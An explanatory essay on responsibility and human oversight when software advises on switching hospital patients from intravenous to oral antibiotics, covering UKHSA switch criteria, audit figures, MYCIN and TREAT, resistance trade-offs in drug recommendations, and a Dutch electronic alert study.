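# Responsibility and human oversight when AI advises on antibiotic prescribing

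## The antibiotic switch and what it means for a system to advise

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Researchers have built such software for antibiotics since the 1970s. It can now inform the intravenous-to-oral switch, when a hospital patient stops receiving antibiotics into a vein and starts taking them by mouth. The software may identify a patient who looks ready to switch, but the prescriber (the clinician who signs the antibiotic order and can change it) makes the final decision. This arrangement leaves open who is responsible if the patient gets worse after the prescriber follows or overrides the advice, and how much of the decision the prescriber really makes.

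### Why patients start on a drip and stay on it

Doctors have good reasons to start intravenous treatment. A drug given straight into the blood reaches a high and steady concentration, which matters in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and in meningitis, where the barrier between blood and brain keeps much of the drug out. Some patients cannot swallow, are vomiting, or absorb little from a swollen gut, and some drugs work poorly by mouth. According to the *Pharmaceutical Journal* article *Switching patients from IV to oral antimicrobials*, 22% of hospital inpatients in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) are on intravenous antibiotics at any one time, a figure from a 2017 report.

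Most of these reasons stop applying within days, as the fever settles, the patient starts eating, and laboratory results narrow down what the infection is. Tablets would then often work just as well, but patients stay on the drip. The same article draws on six studies that attribute this to the hierarchy of medical teams, pressure of work, unfamiliarity with the guidelines, and a belief that intravenous drugs are better. *Barriers to Antimicrobial Prescribing Changes*, a review of 25 years of literature, found that patients often share that belief, and that clinicians rely too heavily on inflammatory markers, the blood tests that rise when the body is inflamed.

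### What each error costs

Switching too early can leave too little of the drug where the bacteria are. The infection then persists or returns, which doctors call treatment failure. If the infection is in a heart valve or the lining of the brain, the patient may die.

The harm from switching too late is harder to see. An intravenous line gives bacteria a way into the blood. *Switching patients from IV to oral antimicrobials* estimates that these lines cause perhaps 9,000 bloodstream infections a year in England, and that cutting the average intravenous course from 3.5 days to 2.5 would prevent 2,570 of them. Both numbers are extrapolations. The second appears to be the first divided by 3.5, a calculation that treats every day with a line as equally risky. Nurses also have to dissolve, dilute and time each intravenous dose, and one systematic review put the chance of at least one mistake in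 intravenous therapy at 73%.

The evidence that late switching lengthens hospital stays is weaker than people tend to assume. Of 23 studies that measured length of stay after a hospital tried to speed up switching, eight found a statistically significant reduction (between 0.7 and 11.1 days), five found a reduction that could be due to chance, and ten found no difference. This is not very surprising, because patients stay in hospital for many reasons besides needing a drip.

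The prescriber is also more likely to be blamed for one error than the other. If an early switch fails, the patient is sick and the prescriber's signature is on the order. A late switch means an extra day of nursing, a slightly higher risk of infection and added cost, but people rarely ask who caused them. A prescriber who wants to avoid blame therefore has some reason to wait, regardless of what is best for the patient on average.

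### The national criteria and the timing of review

*Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (Ross, Swanepoel and colleagues, 2026) splits the switch into two linked judgements. The first is clinical stability, which means the patient is improving and likely to stay well. The second is oral suitability, which means the patient can take and absorb an oral drug and a suitable one exists.

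British hospitals used to write their own rules for both. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the government body that deals with infectious disease, then led a project to agree a common set. Its staff compared 45 hospital policies, reviewed the literature, and ran a Delphi process, in which experts answer questionnaires and discuss the results over several rounds until they reach a consensus. In all, 279 people took part. UKHSA's *National antimicrobial intravenous-to-oral switch (IVOS) criteria for prompt switch for adults* lists the 24 agreed criteria in five sections.

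For clinical stability, the criteria are these:

- The signs and symptoms of infection are improving.
- Temperature has stayed between 36 and 38°C for the past 24 hours.
- The Early Warning Score, which combines bedside measurements such as pulse and breathing rate, is falling.
- The white cell count is moving towards normal and C-reactive protein, an inflammatory marker, is falling. Steroids and other kinds of inflammation can disturb both tests, so a switch may still go ahead if these are the only criteria the patient fails.

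To be suitable for oral treatment, the patient needs a working gut, a safe swallow or a feeding tube, and no vomiting in the last 24 hours. Staff should have no serious worry that the patient will fail to take the tablets. The prescriber also has to find an oral drug that the body absorbs well enough and that is safe with the patient's allergies and other medicines.

Some infections need special consideration, including meningitis, bloodstream infection, endocarditis (infection of the heart's inner lining or valves), osteomyelitis (infection of bone) and undrained abscesses. A specialist may still advise an early switch in these cases.

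British guidance on when to consider the switch has changed. The older toolkit for English hospitals, *Start Smart then Focus*, recommends a review at 48 to 72 hours, when the doctor should stop the antibiotic, switch it to oral, change it, continue it with a date for the next review, or arrange intravenous treatment outside hospital. Many clinicians still think of the review this way. Under the national criteria, clinicians should first consider a switch within 48 hours of the first dose and review the patient every day after that.

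UKHSA also turned the criteria into a one-page form, the *Antimicrobial IVOS decision aid for adults*, which separates advice from decision without a computer. The user first checks for the special infections, then works through the gut and swallowing questions, the symptoms and the infection markers. If the patient passes these checks, there are two possible outcomes. "Prompt for switch" means that a nurse or pharmacist asks the prescriber or an infection specialist to consider switching. "Assess for switch" means that the prescriber or specialist considers the switch, including the choice of drug. The form has space for the assessor's name, the date and the time, so anyone who later wants an explanation knows whom to ask.

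### How many patients switch late

Ross and colleagues report that 19% of patients in England remain on intravenous antibiotics despite meeting the criteria for switching, which they round to "one in five" in their abstract. For this figure they cite an indicator on Fingertips, a government site for public health data, which they consulted in September 2025.

The indicator's title closely matches the wording of an audit in UKHSA's *English surveillance programme for antimicrobial utilisation and resistance (ESPAUR) Report* (2025), the annual national account of antibiotic use and resistance. The audit's figure was 18% (472 of the 2,590 cases hospitals submitted in the last quarter of the 2024 to 2025 financial year). The 19% probably comes from the same audit scheme at another date, though the paper cites only the indicator, not the data behind it.

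If so, the figure covers a narrower group than "patients in England" suggests. The audit grew out of an NHS incentive to reward hospitals for switching patients as soon as they met the national criteria. *Development and implementation of a national antimicrobial intravenous-to-oral switch criteria*, by Harvey, Hand and Ashiru-Oredope, described the incentive while it was still a proposal. By 2024 the scheme was voluntary, and 33 of 135 acute hospital trusts (the bodies that run NHS hospitals) took part. Sixteen met the target of 15% or less, and the others ranged from 16% to 48%. So 18% describes audited patients in the roughly one quarter of trusts that chose to take part, and the remaining trusts could be better or, perhaps more likely, worse.

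Other counts are higher. *Switching patients from IV to oral antimicrobials* describes a 2022 survey of 399 patients in 34 English trusts, in which 161 were suitable for a switch on the day of the audit. That is 40%, although the article prints 43%. University Hospitals Birmingham counted days instead of patients, and found that 29% of 61,649 intravenous treatment days belonged to prescriptions that continued after the patient met local criteria for switching. These measurements need not agree, because they count different things against different rules, but none suggests that late switching is rare.

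Specialists cannot check every patient either. In a hospital, a small team of infection doctors and pharmacists usually leads antimicrobial stewardship, the organised work of using antibiotics well and slowing resistance. Ross and colleagues put the median English hospital at around 550 inpatients, about a third of them on antibiotics. That makes roughly 180 people whose condition changes daily, more than a typical team can review. The practical case for software is that it could find the right patients to check, which is slow work for staff even though checking one patient against the criteria is quick.

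### Why there is often no right answer to score against

Evaluating a system's advice requires comparing it with the correct answer, which is often missing for the antibiotic switch.

Evaluators cannot treat past prescribing decisions as the correct answers. If a fifth of patients stay on intravenous treatment too long, a system that always agrees with past prescribers will get a perfect score while reproducing their delays. Outcomes do not show when to switch either, because when a patient recovers after five days of intravenous treatment, nobody finds out whether two would have been enough.

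The obvious alternative is to score against published criteria, but the score depends heavily on how someone turns the criteria into numbers. Ross and colleagues counted a patient as physiologically ready if five vital signs stayed within set ranges over the next 12 hours. In records from an intensive care unit in Boston, 12.2% of patient-days qualified. When they loosened the ranges, 50.0% of the same patient-days did. Removing breathing rate from the test, which a clinician might reasonably do for someone on a ventilator, raised the share from 12.2% to 27.2%.

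Experts had to negotiate the criteria. Harvey, McLeod and colleagues (2023) collected 33 in the literature review that fed into the national project, and the consensus process ended with 24. Local versions still differ in emphasis. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals' *IV to oral switch policy* (2026) lists stable blood pressure, heart rate and breathing rate alongside a falling early warning score, and allows an oral switch "on a case by case basis" for some of the infections it names as exceptions.

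The deciding fact may also be missing from the record. Two patients can have the same pulse and temperature while one has a wound that looks worse this morning. A commentary from the Society for Healthcare Epidemiology of America (SHEA), *IV to oral antibiotic switch community acquired pneumonia*, raises this problem about a 2026 study of pneumonia in US veterans' hospitals. The commentary calls for more detail about the patients who stayed on intravenous drugs, such as whether their doctors feared they would inhale food or fluid, or whether a laboratory result had changed the plan. Without such details, a justified delay looks the same as a careless one. The extended summary of the English surveillance report, UKHSA's *ESPAUR report 2024 to 2025*, cites a systematic review of antibiotic prescribing in general to make a similar point, that judging whether a prescription was appropriate usually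 takes detailed knowledge of both the drug and the diagnosis.

Some cases are still clear. A patient on the first day of meningitis should stay on the drip, and a patient with a simple urinary infection who has been well and eating for three days should come off it. The disagreement is about the cases in between, which are also where a prescriber would most want advice. This affects blame, because when the prescriber and the system differ on such a case, there may be no fact available, then or later, that shows which was right.

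### From displayed data to action without review

Software can enter this process at several depths. The table sets them out in order, from the least involvement to the most.

| Form | What the software does | What still has to happen before the patient gets tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed data | Puts temperature, blood results and days of treatment on one screen | A clinician looks, notices, judges the case and writes an order |
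| Alert | Signals that a patient meets set criteria | A clinician reads the alert, judges the case and writes an order |
| Ranked list | Sorts patients by how ready they seem | A reviewer starts at the top and judges each case; the prescriber writes an order |
| Recommendation | Proposes the switch for a particular patient, perhaps with a drug and dose | The prescriber agrees and writes an order |
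| Pre-filled order | Drafts the new prescription | The prescriber signs |
| Action without review | Changes the prescription | Nothing; a clinician can only reverse it afterwards |

Only action without review is strictly an automated decision, meaning one that takes effect without a person judging the individual case. Everything above it in the table is nominally decision support, but practice on the ward can differ. Accepting a pre-filled order takes one click, whereas disagreeing with it takes thought and typing. A prescriber who signs thirty of these orders without opening a single record has not judged the individual cases, and the signatures seem to add little. The law has its own tests for where advice ends, and these do not necessarily depend on how the screen is designed.

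Hospital staff have asked for the less directive kinds of help. Liu (2025), in *From drips to decisions*, an audit at an NHS district hospital, called for artificial intelligence to detect patients who meet the criteria and alert the clinical team. Ross and colleagues chose a ranked list, deliberately leaving oral suitability and the final decision to clinicians. A ranked list doesn't recommend treatment for anyone, but it affects which patients get attention. If the team has time for twenty reviews, the patient in sixtieth place gets none from them that day, even though nobody has judged that patient's case. Daily review by the ward's own doctors is supposed to catch such patients, but that works only if the doctors do not come to treat the list as a substitute for their own review.

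Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Ross and colleagues expect that presenting a list instead of a yes-or-no recommendation will reduce this bias but not remove it. They also mention the opposite risk, that clinicians will learn to ignore a system that wrongly flags too many patients. They have not yet tested either on a ward.

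### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose a man with pneumonia is on his third day of intravenous antibiotics. The software recommends switching him to tablets, and a junior doctor agrees and signs the order. The man had vomited overnight, but the nurse recorded it on a paper chart that the software cannot read and the doctor did not open. The patient vomits up the tablets, his pneumonia worsens, and he spends another ten days in hospital.

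Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame for an outcome, and it usually requires some knowledge and some control. The junior doctor had control, but it is arguable whether she should have known about the vomiting. The chart was at the end of the bed, but she had thirty other patients. The managers who put the software on the ward knew it could not read the chart, so they may deserve more of the blame than she does.

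Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask. That duty may fall on the consultant, the senior doctor in charge of the man's care, even though she was at home asleep and may have done nothing wrong. She has to answer to his family and the hospital's investigators.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. In England the hospital, as employer, would normally pay if the junior doctor's conduct fell below the standard of care (what the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician) and this caused the harm. If her conduct met that standard, the man might have no claim against her employer, even though he spent ten days in hospital. People who argue about who is "responsible" for a bad switch are often answering different questions, since blame could rest mainly with the managers, the duty to explain with the consultant, and the duty to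 pay with the hospital or with nobody.

Human oversight covers the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct and stop a system. The junior doctor's review of the recommendation was oversight of one patient's treatment. No prescriber, however careful, can oversee the whole service from one patient's case. That would require someone to collect cases like this one, notice that the software keeps recommending tablets for patients who are vomiting, and have the authority to change it or switch it off.

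### Effects on other patients

Unlike most drugs, an antibiotic can affect people other than the person who takes it. Each course favours the resistant strains a patient carries, and these can then spread from person to person. Antimicrobial resistance is the ability of microbes to survive drugs that used to kill them or stop their growth. UKHSA counted 20,484 bloodstream infections with resistant bacteria in England in 2024, 13.1% more than in 2019.

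The switch is a fairly mild example of this. Moving the same drug from a drip to a tablet changes the route, but the patient's bacteria are still exposed to it. Other people benefit mainly when the tablet is a narrower drug that spares more harmless bacteria, or when the doctor stops treatment after the review.

Even so, the ordinary ways of assigning responsibility work badly for these other people. Someone who catches a resistant infection next year cannot trace it to one prescription, and so has nobody to question or sue. The prescriber knows that such harm happens in general but will never learn who was harmed. A system that advises on antibiotics has to weigh these people's interests against the patient's, even if it gives them zero weight, and its designers choose that weight.

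## Two early antibiotic advisers, MYCIN and TREAT

A group at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s, and Mical Paul, Leonard Leibovici and colleagues developed TREAT in the 2000s. Both systems advised on empirical treatment, in which a doctor has to choose an antibiotic for a very sick patient before the laboratory has identified the bacteria. This decision comes a few days before the switch. MYCIN did well in a blinded test but never went into routine use. TREAT got as far as a randomised trial on hospital wards. Its calculation also counted future resistance as a cost, so whoever set the size of that cost had some influence on every recommendation.

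### MYCIN's rules and its answers to "why"

MYCIN first covered infections of the blood, and the team later added meningitis. A doctor sat at a terminal and typed answers to 50 or 60 questions about one patient. The program then listed the likely organisms and proposed drugs and doses. Its medical knowledge consisted of about 450 if-then rules and about 1,000 facts in tables. One well-known rule is, roughly, that if the organism is gram-positive (a result from a laboratory dye test), is round, and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

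The program worked backwards from the goal of finding which organisms needed treatment. It looked for rules that could settle this, then for the facts those rules required. When no rule could supply a fact, the program put a question on the screen. In a transcript from SAILDART (1981), an archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, the doctor answers yes to a question about headache, dizziness or lethargy. The next question is about signs a physician has observed, such as a stiff neck or seizures. After another yes, the program links the patient's spinal fluid cultures to meningitis.

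The 0.7 in the streptococcus rule is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (the evidence rules the conclusion out) and 1 (the evidence proves it). According to *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), expert physicians estimated these numbers. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, the combined factor is x + y(1 − x). So if another rule supports streptococcus at 0.4, it adds 40% of the 0.3 remaining between 0.7 and 1, and the combined factor is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82.

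*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how the team first tried to define the factors as probabilities and then gave up. One difficulty was that probability theory would require an expert who thinks some evidence supports streptococcus at 0.7 to think the same evidence supports "not streptococcus" at 0.3, and experts usually don't.

When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer. Typing WHY again displayed the next rule in the chain, and so on up to the goal. Typing HOW displayed the rules that had established a particular fact. MYCIN took these explanations from its list of the rules it had used, so they were accurate records of the computation.

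But MYCIN's explanations did not include the reasons for its rules. It had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children because the drug stains growing teeth, but that fact was not part of the program's reasoning. A doctor treating a dying child with no other drug available would need to know it to decide whether to break the rule. So even an accurate explanation can leave a doctor unable to judge an exception, a problem that also affects explanations in current systems.

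MYCIN also depended on the doctor to enter sensible facts. The computer scientist John McCarthy once maliciously entered that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, and the program accepted it.

### A blinded comparison with specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with nine human prescribers. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital. Five Stanford specialists, a more junior infectious disease doctor (a fellow), a resident and a medical student each prescribed for every case, using the same written summaries as MYCIN. The ninth set of human prescriptions was the treatment the patients had actually received.

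Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the experts did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. They marked each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases that at least five of the eight experts accepted, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
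|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant, but that comparison included the student, so it doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. A fair conclusion is that on ten hard cases, outside experts disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's own faculty.

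The eight experts often disagreed with everyone's prescriptions, accepting on average only 55.5% of the specialists'. MYCIN's three failures suggest why. In all three cases the program recommended penicillin alone, while many or most of the experts wanted two drugs until the laboratory had identified the organism. In one of them, four experts chose penicillin as MYCIN had, and the other four rated it unacceptable.

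The doctors who had treated these patients erred instead by prescribing too many drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough. Yet a majority of the experts also approved their prescriptions in seven cases. The experts disagreed at least partly about how much extra cover is worth having, and a better diagnosis does not fully settle that.

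### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

MYCIN's developers could have tested it on real patients with fairly little extra work. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, they explain that they decided not to because they expected doctors to reject it for "mundane reasons". Most doctors were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. A doctor who did want advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in a long series of answers, many of them laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine, and a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour when it was busy.

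The project also ran short of money and people. Two of its medical experts were leaving Stanford. Medical funders wanted a finished product, and after the first three years only the computer science side received grants. The computer scientists had found flaws in MYCIN's design that they preferred to address in a new system. Active research on the program ended in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date.

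Legal worries played a smaller part in the decision. Yu and colleagues listed legal implications among the questions their study left open. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the team's closing account, says that a doctor who prescribes without understanding the possible causes and the alternative treatments may be legally negligent. On this view, following unexplained advice is a legal risk. That gave the team a reason to build WHY and HOW, but they do not offer it as a reason for stopping. To explain why nobody used MYCIN routinely, they cite expensive computers, gaps in its medical knowledge and an awkward interface.

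Experience with the team's next system, ONCOCIN, supports this account. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy, and Stanford's cancer clinic began limited use of it in May 1981. The doctors there could be sued for negligence like any others, but the practical obstacles were much smaller. A session took five to seven minutes and replaced a form that the doctor would otherwise have filled in by hand. The comparison is imperfect, because ONCOCIN followed written treatment protocols, which probably gave doctors more legal cover than MYCIN's advice would have.

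These practical obstacles remain, though the technology has changed since the 1970s. *Artificial Intelligence for improving decision making in bacterial infection management*, a review of research up to March 2025, concludes that AI systems for infection "have largely failed to integrate into clinical settings". The reasons it gives include narrowly defined tasks, neglect of how staff actually work, and the lack of proper ways to evaluate the systems.

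### How TREAT chose a drug

When Stanford's researchers devised certainty factors, many people in artificial intelligence doubted that probability theory was practical for such systems, according to *The Certainty Factor Model*. TREAT's developers did use it, in a causal probabilistic network, which is a map of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. For example, bacteria in the lungs can cause pneumonia, and pneumonia can cause fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray. When a doctor enters the effects, the software works back to the probable causes. It can estimate where the infection is, which bacteria are responsible, and how likely each antibiotic is to work against them (the drug's coverage).

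Coverage alone would nearly always favour the drug that kills the most kinds of bacteria. TREAT therefore subtracted costs from the expected benefit, including a cost for future resistance, and recommended the drug with the best balance. A simplified version of the calculation looks like this:

net value = (coverage × benefit of effective treatment) − price and side effects − (resistance weight × resistance score)

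Suppose a patient certainly has an infection, and the network gives an 80% chance that bacterium A is the cause and a 20% chance that it is bacterium B. These numbers are invented. A broad drug works against 95% of the strains of each bacterium, so its coverage is 95%. A narrow drug works against 95% of the strains of A but only 45% of those of B, so its coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 85%.

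Suppose effective treatment is worth 100 points. Price and side effects subtract 3 points from the broad drug's value and 1 from the narrow drug's. The broad drug has a resistance score of 10 and the narrow drug a score of 2. If the resistance score has a weight of zero, the broad drug is worth 95 − 3 = 92 points and the narrow drug 85 − 1 = 84. The table shows how these values change as the weight increases.

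| Resistance weight | Broad drug | Narrow drug | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 84 | Broad |
| 0.5 | 87 | 83 | Broad |
| 1 | 82 | 82 | Tie |
| 2 | 72 | 80 | Narrow |

The patient and the bacteria are the same in every row. At a weight of 2, the software recommends a drug that is ten percentage points less likely to work, because someone decided that the protection against resistance is worth the added risk to the patient.

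### The trial

TREAT's developers tested it in a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole wards to use a system or go without it. This design suits a system that advises doctors, because a doctor who had used TREAT for one patient would remember its recommendations when treating the next. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, reports that the trial involved 2,326 patients and that 73% of patients on the wards with TREAT received appropriate empirical treatment, against 64% on the control wards (an adjusted odds ratio of 1.48). "Appropriate" means that the drug worked against the organism responsible, which researchers can judge only when they know what the organism was.

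Among patients whose treatment the researchers could judge, that is roughly one more in eleven who got an effective drug from the start. Where doctors followed one of TREAT's first three recommendations, 85% of patients did. I would not rely much on that number alone, because doctors chose when to follow the advice and may have followed it more often in easier cases.

 

Leibovici, Kariv and Paul (2013) report in *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT* that TREAT shortened hospital stays and that doctors used fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics. They note that the trial was too small to show a difference in deaths after one month.

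More patients got a drug that worked, while the use of broad drugs fell. So the interests of present and future patients conflict less than the worked example might suggest. Doctors often prescribe broadly because they don't know which bacteria they are treating, and better estimates can both help the patient and reduce the use of broad drugs. The conflict remains when, even with the best available estimate, doctors must choose between more coverage for this patient and less resistance for others.

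### Accepting a trade-off that someone else set

A prescriber who sees only "narrow drug recommended" cannot tell whether the software estimated that the narrow drug covers the infection just as well as a broader one, or estimated that it covers the infection less well and gave priority to other people's interests. The prescriber can check the medical estimate of coverage against the patient's results. Giving priority to other people's interests is a value judgement, which the prescriber may accept without knowing that anyone made it.

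How much value to place on treating the patient is also a choice. In *Choosing wisely antibiotic treatment to reduce futile therapy*, Paul and Eliakim Raz describe a project to add an end-of-life prediction to TREAT. They reasoned that antibiotics at the end of life are sometimes futile and contribute to resistance. They developed a score for elderly inpatients that predicts death within 30 days from causes other than infection, to see how it would affect the system's advice.

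In the worked example, such a prediction could change the recommendation. With the resistance weight at 0.5, the broad drug won by 87 points to 83. Suppose the weight stays the same, but the software halves the benefit of treatment to 50 points because it expects the patient to die soon of something else. The broad drug is then worth 47.5 − 3 − 5 = 39.5 points and the narrow drug 42.5 − 1 − 1 = 40.5, so the software recommends the narrow drug instead. A doctor might well agree with this adjustment, but the patient's family could reasonably expect the doctor to know about it.

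The prescriber in this example controls the order but may know nothing about the resistance weight, and the people who chose that weight have never met the patient. It seems wrong to hold the prescriber fully responsible for a trade-off the screen did not show, although a prescriber who knows the system counts resistance has some duty to ask how.

Doctors without software make trade-offs too, and theirs are even harder to inspect. *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management* describes how worry about the individual patient pushes doctors to prescribe broad-spectrum drugs before they know the cause, and how some doctors interviewed in Singapore kept to this preference against advice. In effect, these doctors give resistance a low weight, though few would put a number on it. People can at least argue about and change a number in a program if they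 can see it, for instance on a screen that shows each drug's coverage separately from its resistance cost.

### The proposal to build ethics into the software

In *Developing moral AI to support antimicrobial decision making*, Bolton, Badea and colleagues (2022) argue that antibiotic systems must morally balance the interests of the patient against those of wider society, including future society. They suggest that developers draw on established ethical theories to do this. They mostly discuss utilitarianism, which judges an action by how much well-being it produces, and apply it using the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's "felicific calculus".

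Bentham's calculus scores a pleasure or pain on seven features. For the decision to start an antibiotic, Bolton and colleagues fill them in as follows:

- Intensity is highly positive, because treatment may save the patient's life.
- Duration is positive, because the patient may gain years of life.
- Certainty is neutral without more information. The drug may not help, and there is always some risk of resistance.
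- Propinquity, meaning how soon the effects arrive, is also neutral, since both the cure and the evolution of resistance can begin at once.
- Fecundity and purity, which concern whether further pleasures or pains will follow, get no score.
- Extent, the number of people affected, has an "immense negative utility", because resistance may harm everyone.

They conclude that prescribing is justified only if the gain to the patient outweighs the harm to everyone else. They think this could happen only if the patient were a "utility monster", an imaginary being who gets far more well-being out of things than other people do, and they consider such a case improbable. Taken literally, this means doctors should almost never prescribe antibiotics, even for meningitis.

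The last line of the calculus is mistaken because it compares the benefit of one course of treatment with the total harm of resistance, which comes from billions of courses. It should compare that benefit with the harm that this one course adds.

A rough calculation shows how large that harm would have to be. Suppose an antibiotic raises a severely ill patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points. Counting only deaths, the harm to others would outweigh this benefit if each such course caused more than a tenth of a death on average. The median English hospital has about 180 inpatients on antibiotics at a time, so if a course lasts a week, it gives about 9,400 courses a year. At a tenth of a death each, these would cause about 940 deaths. If each of England's 135 acute trusts had one such hospital, the total would be about 126,000 deaths a year. That is six times the number of resistant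 bloodstream infections that UKHSA counted in England in 2024, and many of those patients survived.

The estimate leaves out resistant infections elsewhere in the body, and harm in other countries and later years. But it also attributes all of the resistance to hospital prescribing, when family doctors and farms contribute too. Even if the estimate were wrong by a large factor, a life-saving course would still be worth giving.

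The result changes when the patient has little to gain. If an antibiotic does nothing for a viral cold, even a very small contribution to resistance makes prescribing it wrong. The same goes for extra days of treatment after the infection has cleared, or for a broad drug when a narrow one would work as well. A reasonable resistance weight would mainly affect cases like these.

The doctor's duty to the patient is a separate objection. Patients accept examinations, needles and drugs on the understanding that the doctor is acting for them. A doctor who withheld an effective drug from someone with meningitis to protect strangers would betray that understanding, even if the benefit to the strangers outweighed the harm to the patient. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge this view in discussing duty-based ethical theories. They note that the professional duties set out by the General Medical Council,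 which regulates British doctors, make care of the patient the primary concern, but that these duties are general and not designed for the dilemma that resistance creates. The duty to the patient still allows doctors to consider other people, for example by choosing the narrower of two drugs that would work about equally well, and doctors already work within limits on which drugs they may use.

The best reply on behalf of Bolton and colleagues is that the problem arose from looking at one course at a time. Every prescriber can truthfully say that one more course makes almost no difference, yet together they cause enormous harm. This reply is stronger for software, because a resistance weight affects every patient the system advises on rather than a single doctor's decision. Its designers are therefore choosing a policy and should judge it by its total effects.

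This seems right, and is a good argument against setting the weight at zero. But it doesn't justify the original claim, because a policy's total benefits count as well as its total harms. A policy of treating meningitis causes some resistance and saves a great many people with meningitis. Bolton and colleagues also accept that certainty and propinquity cannot be settled without more information, and they want AI models to estimate a drug's likely benefit against its effect on resistance. With real estimates in place of "immense negative utility", their method would resemble TREAT's and would recommend antibiotics for many patients.

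Another difficulty is that they favour maximising "total-average utility", which they describe as the average happiness of people who are currently alive. This measure leaves out people not yet born, who will suffer much of the harm from resistance. A developer who wants to protect future patients would need a different measure, and would then have to decide whether an infection in 2060 counts as much as one this week, which more clinical data would not settle.

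Bolton and colleagues accept that developers, regulators and users may favour different ethical theories, and suggest that systems could reflect this. Systems at two hospitals might then give different advice about identical patients because their suppliers held different moral views. Bolton and colleagues also observe that clinicians currently have to justify their decisions in a dispute, and expect that developers will need to be similarly accountable. The developers of a system like TREAT would have to explain how they chose the resistance weight, including to a patient who received the narrower drug and did not recover.

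## Ward alerts and pharmacist protocols

Most published attempts to speed up the switch have used a short list of fixed criteria, which is much simpler than MYCIN or TREAT. Obed-Arthur, Lim and Dunsmure (2026), in *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions*, reviewed 58 studies from 1995 to 2024 on pneumonia or antibiotics used for chest infections. Forty involved a guideline or protocol, 21 gave pharmacists a leading role, and only five used computerised decision support. Most of the 58 studies reported intravenous courses one to four days shorter, with similar clinical results.

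A hospital can apply its criteria for switching patients to tablets through alerts or a pharmacist protocol. An alert leaves the decision to the prescriber, while under a protocol, hospital policy lets a pharmacist change the route without asking a doctor for a new order. The criteria can be much the same, but the choice of arrangement determines who has to act before the patient gets tablets, and therefore who has to explain a switch that goes badly.

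### A paper notice on the third day

The Canisius-Wilhelmina Hospital in Nijmegen, a Dutch teaching hospital with 455 beds, tried an alert on its internal medicine wards. As Berrevoets, Pot and colleagues (2017), in *An electronic trigger tool to optimise intravenous to oral antibiotic switch*, describe it, a program searched the pharmacy and laboratory databases every morning for intravenous antibiotic orders that were 48 to 72 hours old. It dropped an order if any of these applied:

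- The patient's C-reactive protein had risen during treatment.
- The patient had very few white blood cells.
- All the patient's medicines, or all their food, went in through a vein, which suggested that they could not take anything by mouth.
- The drug or the dose pointed to a severe infection such as endocarditis or meningitis.

For each remaining order, the program produced a written notice with the patient's details, the antibiotic and some possible oral replacements. The department secretary gave it to the doctor during the ward round. The doctor decided what to do and filled in a form, listing any reasons against a switch. If the patient was still on the drip two days later and still passed the checks, the program produced a second and final notice. The hospital sent out no notices at weekends.

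Along with the notices, doctors got a pocket card with the switch protocol. Once a week, an infectious disease specialist spent 15 minutes going through some of the completed forms with them, including decisions he thought were wrong.

Berrevoets and colleagues evaluated the alert and the teaching with a controlled interrupted time series. This method fits a trend line to the monthly figures before a change and looks for a jump when the change begins, while a control group shows whether the jump would have happened anyway. They compared the internal medicine wards with all the other wards in the hospital, using data from the 13 months before the alert and the 13 months after it. At the start, about half of the intravenous orders in both groups ran for more than 72 hours. That share fell by 19.3 percentage points on the internal medicine wards and by 6.1 points on the others, which leaves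 13.2 points for the alert and the teaching together. The paper's conclusion overstates the effect as 19% because it doesn't subtract the fall on the other wards.

The typical intravenous course on the internal medicine wards also shortened, from 4.0 days to 3.2, but the difference from the control wards could be due to chance. The control wards were also not a close match, because their patients were about 14 years younger on average and they included every other specialty in the hospital.

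### What doctors did with the wrong notices

For the first four months, a specialist also judged the flagged orders individually. He could not assess 29 of the 223 orders because the notice fell on a weekend or nobody returned the form. Among the other 194 orders, 78 (40%) were for patients who were not ready to switch, and the doctors kept all of them on the drip. The doctors switched 84 (72%) of the 116 patients who were ready.

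Two in five of the notices were wrong, and the doctors followed none of those, which is encouraging evidence about automation bias. The evidence would be stronger if someone independent had judged the decisions. The specialist who assessed them also ran the weekly teaching, and he relied partly on the reasons the doctors had written on their forms.

All the errors he did find were delays, in 32 patients who should have switched and didn't. That fits the prescriber's incentive to wait.

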